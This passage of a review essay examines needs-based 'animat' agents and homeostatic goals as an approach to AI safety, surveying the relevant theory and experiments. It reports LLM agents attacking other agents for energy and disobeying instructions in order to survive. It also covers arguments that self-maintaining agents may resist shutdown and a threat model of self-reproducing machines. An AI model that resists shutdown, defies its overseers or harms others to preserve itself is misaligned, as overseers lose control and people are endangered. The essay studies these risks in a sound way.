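Strannegård's animats lack this protection, but quantilizing is compatible with bounded needs. An animat could quantilize by choosing at random among the better actions that well-trained animats usually take. The random exploration in the 2018 model would not provide the same protection, because it fires arbitrary sets of motors, whether or not those movements are known to be safe.

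### Drives that concern other people

Limiting a drive does not determine what the drive is for. Byrnes compares the reward function of a future brain-like AGI with the innate drives of humans, which he locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He argues that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from these drives. If programmers give an AGI the wrong reward function, it will be indifferent to whether people live or die, and Byrnes considers finding the right one an unsolved problem.

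One of Strannegård's animats that needs only energy and water has no reason to care about people, however well the limits on those needs work. Strannegård proposes to remedy this by training animats with praise and blame, as people train dogs. Byrnes doubts that early training would last, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning in the real world and settle into whatever behaviour suited its drives there. He compares it with children who move to a distant city and drop the habits their parents taught them. A permanent need for approval might influence behaviour for longer than training alone, but only if people continued to control the approval.

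Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025, revised 2026) that care for others could develop in an AI without anyone programming it. They propose agents that can suffer damage and die, and so must maintain themselves. Over a long life, such an agent does best by increasing its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence the future states of its surroundings. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it has a reason to help those it depends on. It may even come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. Experience of irreversible damage should also make it wary of drastic actions.

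In this theory the homeostatic need is bounded, but the agent tries to meet it by seeking as much control over its future as it can get, which is what Omohundro and Bostrom warned about. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown, but they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

The argument for care also depends on the agent continuing to need others. An AI that could repair itself and produce its own electricity would have less reason to look after people. Even an AI that needed people might not protect their lives, since farmers depend on their cattle and keep them healthy but still decide when they die. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation in which agents helped a partner only when the partner's needs were part of their own drive, which suggests that designers would have to build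 in concern for others. Strannegård's model could include this as a need that became less satisfied whenever a person was in distress. The animat might then try to stop the person from showing distress instead of relieving it, so the choice of sensor would matter as much as the choice of need.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) recommends expecting less of alignment. "Bounded" here describes the alignment, not the agent's goals. An agent has bounded alignment if almost everyone it affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time, which is about as much as one can expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. Minai thinks more is impossible in principle, because a useful AGI needs autonomy, creativity and motives of its own, which also enable it to disobey and deceive. He would teach it values in stages from the beginning, as people teach children, and design it so that it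 and humans could understand each other.

This is close to Strannegård's comparison with dogs, but it conflicts with his wish for proofs that an agent never takes certain actions. It also assumes a survival drive. Minai thinks an agent's other drives, including dominance-seeking, develop from self-preservation, and he calls kill switches counterproductive and futile.

"Almost always" may be too weak a standard for machines that people can copy. Minai imagines millions or billions of autonomous agents. If a billion of them each made 1,000 decisions a day, and one decision in a million was unacceptable, they would make a million unacceptable decisions every day. A badly behaved dog can do limited harm, and its owner can usually restrain it. Minai concedes that people may be no more able to constrain a much more intelligent AGI than chimpanzees are to constrain people.

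An AI may not need great intelligence to do serious harm. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, points out that bacteria and invasive species spread without planning. He thinks "biodigital agents", machines that obtain their own energy and reproduce, could become dangerous long before anyone builds a superintelligence. He proposes engineering standards that forbid machines to harvest energy directly from their environment, energy audits to detect machines that have begun to act for themselves, and containment methods borrowed from epidemic control.

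Strannegård's 2020 animats seek energy, reproduce and evolve, so they have most of the properties on Hossaini's list. They are harmless because their energy is a number in a simulation. The 2018 paper suggests moving trained animats into robot bodies, but a robot that could not build another robot still could not reproduce.

If artificial animals could reproduce outside a simulation, a ceiling on each animal's needs would not limit what the population consumed. One rabbit eats a modest amount of grass, but a population that doubles every generation is about a million times larger after 20 generations. Hossaini's ban on harvesting energy would address this, because the machines would depend on electricity that people supply. But each machine would then have a reason to secure that supply, and people could cut off a machine's power only while they controlled the supply.

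## What experiments with needs-based agents have tested

Researchers have tested few of these arguments so far. In his own simulations, Strannegård has mostly examined the more basic question of whether an animal can learn to stay alive with only its needs to guide it. Other researchers have come closer to safety questions by giving agents a hungry partner or asking language models to hold a quantity at a target.

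### The sheep worlds

In 2018 Strannegård and colleagues ran eight experiments, each with a single animat because their program could not yet handle several at once. The first used the world of grass, sand and water from the earlier example. The animat, a sheep, started without knowing what was edible. By tick 20 its preferences had settled, and it then alternated between eating and drinking according to which need was more pressing. It was still alive when the run ended at tick 100.

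A control sheep that acts at random soon dies. Outliving it is easy, since a sheep can try to eat or drink on any of the three blocks, and four of these six combinations reduce the satisfaction of both needs by 0.05.

The next two worlds have better controls, which differ from the animat in only one ability. In the second world, a swamp lies between the grass and the water, and eating or drinking there makes the sheep vomit. At tick 25 the animat adds a node to its memory that combines two sensor signals, and it survives. The control, which cannot form new concepts, dies. In the third world, some of the water is poisonous and looks exactly like good water, but it always has sand to its left. The animat adds a node for "red, then blue" at tick 75, after encountering the sequence once. The control cannot learn sequences and dies at tick 100.

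The other five experiments concern a copepod, a frog, a toad, a fish and a bee. The frog learns in only three ticks that it must extend both hind legs to jump. The fish starts at the harmful end of a row of seven blocks and learns to swim to the other end.

The bee simulation is the most relevant to safety. The bee lives in a field with 12 attractive flowers, and each flower turns into grass once the bee has taken its nectar. By tick 161 the bee has collected all the available nectar. Its need for energy is bounded by a ceiling, but it kept feeding because its metabolism keeps lowering its energy. The simulation stopped at tick 200, too early to tell whether the bee would starve.

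Strannegård and colleagues plot one run for each animat and give no averages, so the exact ticks matter less than which animats survived. The sheep survived because they could learn. No animat had an unlimited goal, so the experiments do not show whether the ceiling on the sheep's needs affected how they behaved towards their surroundings.

### Wolves, copepods and goats

Strannegård and colleagues used Ecotwin to study whole populations. They trained simulated wolves and deer, then turned on reproduction, giving each animal some probability of producing offspring as a simplification. They ran the simulation twice from the same starting point. Both times the grass increased first, then the deer, then the wolves, and they declined in a similar order. Ecologists call this pattern a Lotka-Volterra cycle, after a pair of equations for predators and prey.

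The wolves show why a limited appetite does not protect others. A wolf's energy has an upper limit, but the wolf gets that energy by killing deer. The limit may reduce how many deer a wolf has reason to kill, but it gives the wolf no reason to look for harmless food. An AI with a modest need for electricity could be just as dangerous to anyone whose electricity it took.

In the second study, simulated copepods and the krill that hunt them trained for 1 million time steps. The copepods then rose to the surface at night to feed and sank by day, when krill can see them more easily. They also fled from predators and avoided their smell. Real copepods do all of this. Strannegård and colleagues present the daily migration as emergent, since nobody programmed the movements. But the designers made the copepods' happiness depend on light as well as energy, which supplied part of the motive for leaving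 the bright surface.

The third study tested reflexes. Goats lived among green grass that was good for them, yellow grass that was bad but not deadly, and red grass that killed them. They could inherit three genes, each for a reflex that stopped them from eating one of these colours, and a fourth, "blue" gene that had no effect. The gene against red grass came to dominate the population, because a goat cannot learn from a mistake that kills it. The gene against yellow grass had no clear advantage over the blue one, presumably because goats could learn to avoid yellow grass. The gene against green grass kept dying out, and only mutation brought it back.

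Evolution may not preserve reflexes that are meant to safeguard people. It favoured the reflex against red grass because that reflex protected the goat. A reflex that protected people without helping or harming the animal would resemble the blue gene, which selection neither favours nor removes. If it kept the animal from something useful, it would resemble the gene against green grass. Designers who let their agents evolve would therefore have to exempt such reflexes from mutation, or remove any offspring that lacked them.

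### Comparing rewards

Two studies compared needs-based learning with alternatives. In *Exploration Strategies for Homeostatic Agents*, Andersson, Strandman and Strannegård tested two exploration strategies that take the animat's current need levels into account. Both outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning that ignored those levels, across a range of environments. This is evidence that an animat does better when it can tell how hungry it is, but it doesn't show what effect a limit on hunger has.

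Kleve and Ferrari found that earlier homeostatic rewards failed in environments where the animats eventually die. This may be because death, like a sudden shutdown, carries no penalty if the simulation records no reward after it. If a predator kills a full animat, that animat has collected the same total reward as one that stays full and survives, so the learning algorithm does little to favour escape.

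Kleve and Ferrari's own rewards worked better. Of the two versions they tested, one was the best in every environment and taught the animats all six behaviours the researchers wanted, including quick escapes. Both versions also beat a reward for staying alive, so an agent that looks after its needs may survive better than one that is rewarded for surviving.

The weakness of the earlier rewards could be useful, though, in a machine that people may have to switch off, because an agent that loses nothing by dying has no incentive to resist shutdown. A reward that produces a better copepod might therefore also make a machine harder to turn off.

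### What the animals could not do

Strannegård's simulations could not have revealed most of the dangers that alignment researchers worry about, because the animals had no opportunity to cause them. The sheep could eat, drink and move left or right. The deer and wolves could stand, walk, run and turn. None of them could stockpile food, and they had no off switch to avoid and no human trainer to obey or deceive. None of the eight experiments in the 2018 paper tested its proposal for a need that people control with praise and blame.

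Making the agents more intelligent would not fill these gaps by itself. Strannegård and colleagues report that their 2020 model learned simple forms of language and arithmetic, but these abilities do not make an animat more useful for studying shutdown unless researchers also give it a reason and a way to resist.

Hoarding would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could let the sheep carry grass to a barn, make the supply of grass unreliable, and compare sheep whose energy stops at 1 with sheep whose energy can rise without limit. If both groups stored the same amount, the limit on energy would have done little to reduce hoarding.

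### Helping a hungry partner

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), a paper by other researchers, tests whether homeostatic agents care for each other. Its experiment is based on studies of capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and at each step an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low unless it eats. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the episode ends for both.

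Yoshida and Man varied whether the possessor could observe its partner's energy and whether the partner's hunger counted as part of the possessor's own drive. They trained 20 possessors for each of the four combinations. Possessors without the shared drive rarely passed food, even when they could see that their partner was starving, and the episodes stayed short. When possessors had the shared drive, both agents stayed alive for long periods. Those that had the shared drive but could not see the partner's energy passed food constantly as a precaution, while those that could also see it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry.

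An agent that passes food to its partner instead of eating it risks going hungry, so an agent driven only by its own needs should always eat. In the coupled conditions, Yoshida and Man add half of the partner's drive to the drive of the agent holding the food. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and about 3 when it is low. If both agents are hungry, eating therefore lowers the holder's total drive by about 2.9, and feeding the partner lowers it by about 1.5. The holder does best to eat first and then feed its partner, and neither has to starve because both can survive several hungry steps.

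The results were similar in two larger environments. In the first, the possessor had to fetch food and carry it along a row of five positions. In the second, both agents moved freely in a field, and either could become too weak to move or have an accident and then depend on the other for food. Although each agent might later need help, they still did not help each other without the shared drive.

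This counts against the hope of Christov-Moore and colleagues that vulnerable agents will come to care for those they depend on. It does not refute the idea, because accidents happened only about once in 2,000 steps, and these small networks may have been unable to learn that helping has later benefits. But it suggests that designers should not rely on care developing by itself.

The experiment also made empathy easy by including the partner's true energy level in the possessor's drive. A robot would have to infer a person's needs from words, expressions or sensors. Yoshida and Man suggest that future agents could infer needs from emotional behaviour. They did not test a famine in which only one agent could live. In that case, a possessor with a weight of one half would probably save itself.

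### Survival against instructions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no built-in need for energy. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave them one in a simulated world. An agent uses energy with every step and dies when it runs out. The researchers told the agents these rules and the available actions but did not tell them to survive.

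In one test, two agents stand next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Either can attack the other and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with a neutral description and again with one that called it a game. In another test, they told agents to fetch a treasure, either by a safe path or through a lethal poison zone. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or complied:

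| Model | Attacked (neutral) | Attacked ("game") | Complied (safe path) | Complied (poison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 100 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83.3 |

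Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models habits that favour survival. The table supports a weaker claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always obeyed the order to cross the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked but usually disobeyed. A single survival instinct would not produce this pattern. GPT-4o also attacked much less often when the researchers called the situation a game. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition.

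Even so, this is closer to a test of obedience than anything in Strannegård's simulations, and several models disobeyed an instruction when obeying would have killed them. The same study also hints that having enough energy does not make every agent stop. In a world with plenty of food and a limit on reproduction, GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had enough energy, whereas GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

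### Keeping a quantity in range

Pihlakas has built tests based on his case for homeostatic goals. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents simulated grid worlds for detecting failures such as maximising something that should be kept at a target level, or using up a shared resource. He and Sruthi Susan Kuriakose later removed the spatial part, so that a language model reads a few numbers at each step and replies with the amounts to consume. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used this format to test GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with ten trials of 100 steps for each task.

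Both models mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target, but when they had to manage two, they often did well at first and then lost control of one. Each quantity had a target of 100 and drifted randomly by a few units per step, so a model sometimes had to add a little and sometimes had to wait. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to the target for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 units too high. In another, it added 15, then 20, then 25, and eventually 325 units in a single step. The second quantity ended 10,978 units above its target, while the first was 3 units off.

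The models had the information they needed to avoid this. They received the current levels at every step and a reward that fell when a quantity rose too far.

The models also had trouble when more was always better but each extra unit was worth less. They could collect at most ten units per step, and the best strategy was to divide them between two goods. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even division, but from step 11 onwards it collected ten units of the first good at every step and none of the second. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to balance the goods improved performance but did not eliminate such failures.

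In another task, the food supply grew back more slowly when there was less of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, while GPT-4o mini often harvested too little. Neither found a steady harvest that made good use of the supply.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, explains that averages would hide the patterns, since each failure starts at a different step and may affect either quantity. It adds that some trials went well to the end, but a model that began to fail usually did not recover. Examples are the right way to show what a failure looks like, but a designer choosing between systems would also need the rates.

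The cause is uncertain too. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising, or may copy their own recent actions instead of responding to the current numbers. The second explanation fits the most extreme trial well, because a system trained to predict the next word would tend to continue a sequence like 15, 20, 25, 30. The models could see their earlier replies but did not need them for the task. Repeating the trials without this history would show how much of the problem comes from copying.

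The experiments ran mostly in January and February 2025, on two small models released in 2024. The paper's February 2026 revision adds no newer models, so the results are a poor guide to how often the best models of late 2026 would fail.

These experiments show that an agent can receive a bounded goal and still behave as if it had an unbounded one. Strannegård's 2018 animats have some protection against this, because their decision rule is fixed and depends on the current levels of their needs. Ecotwin's animals lack that rule, so their neural networks have to learn when to stop, and animals that learn this in training may still not stop in an unfamiliar situation.
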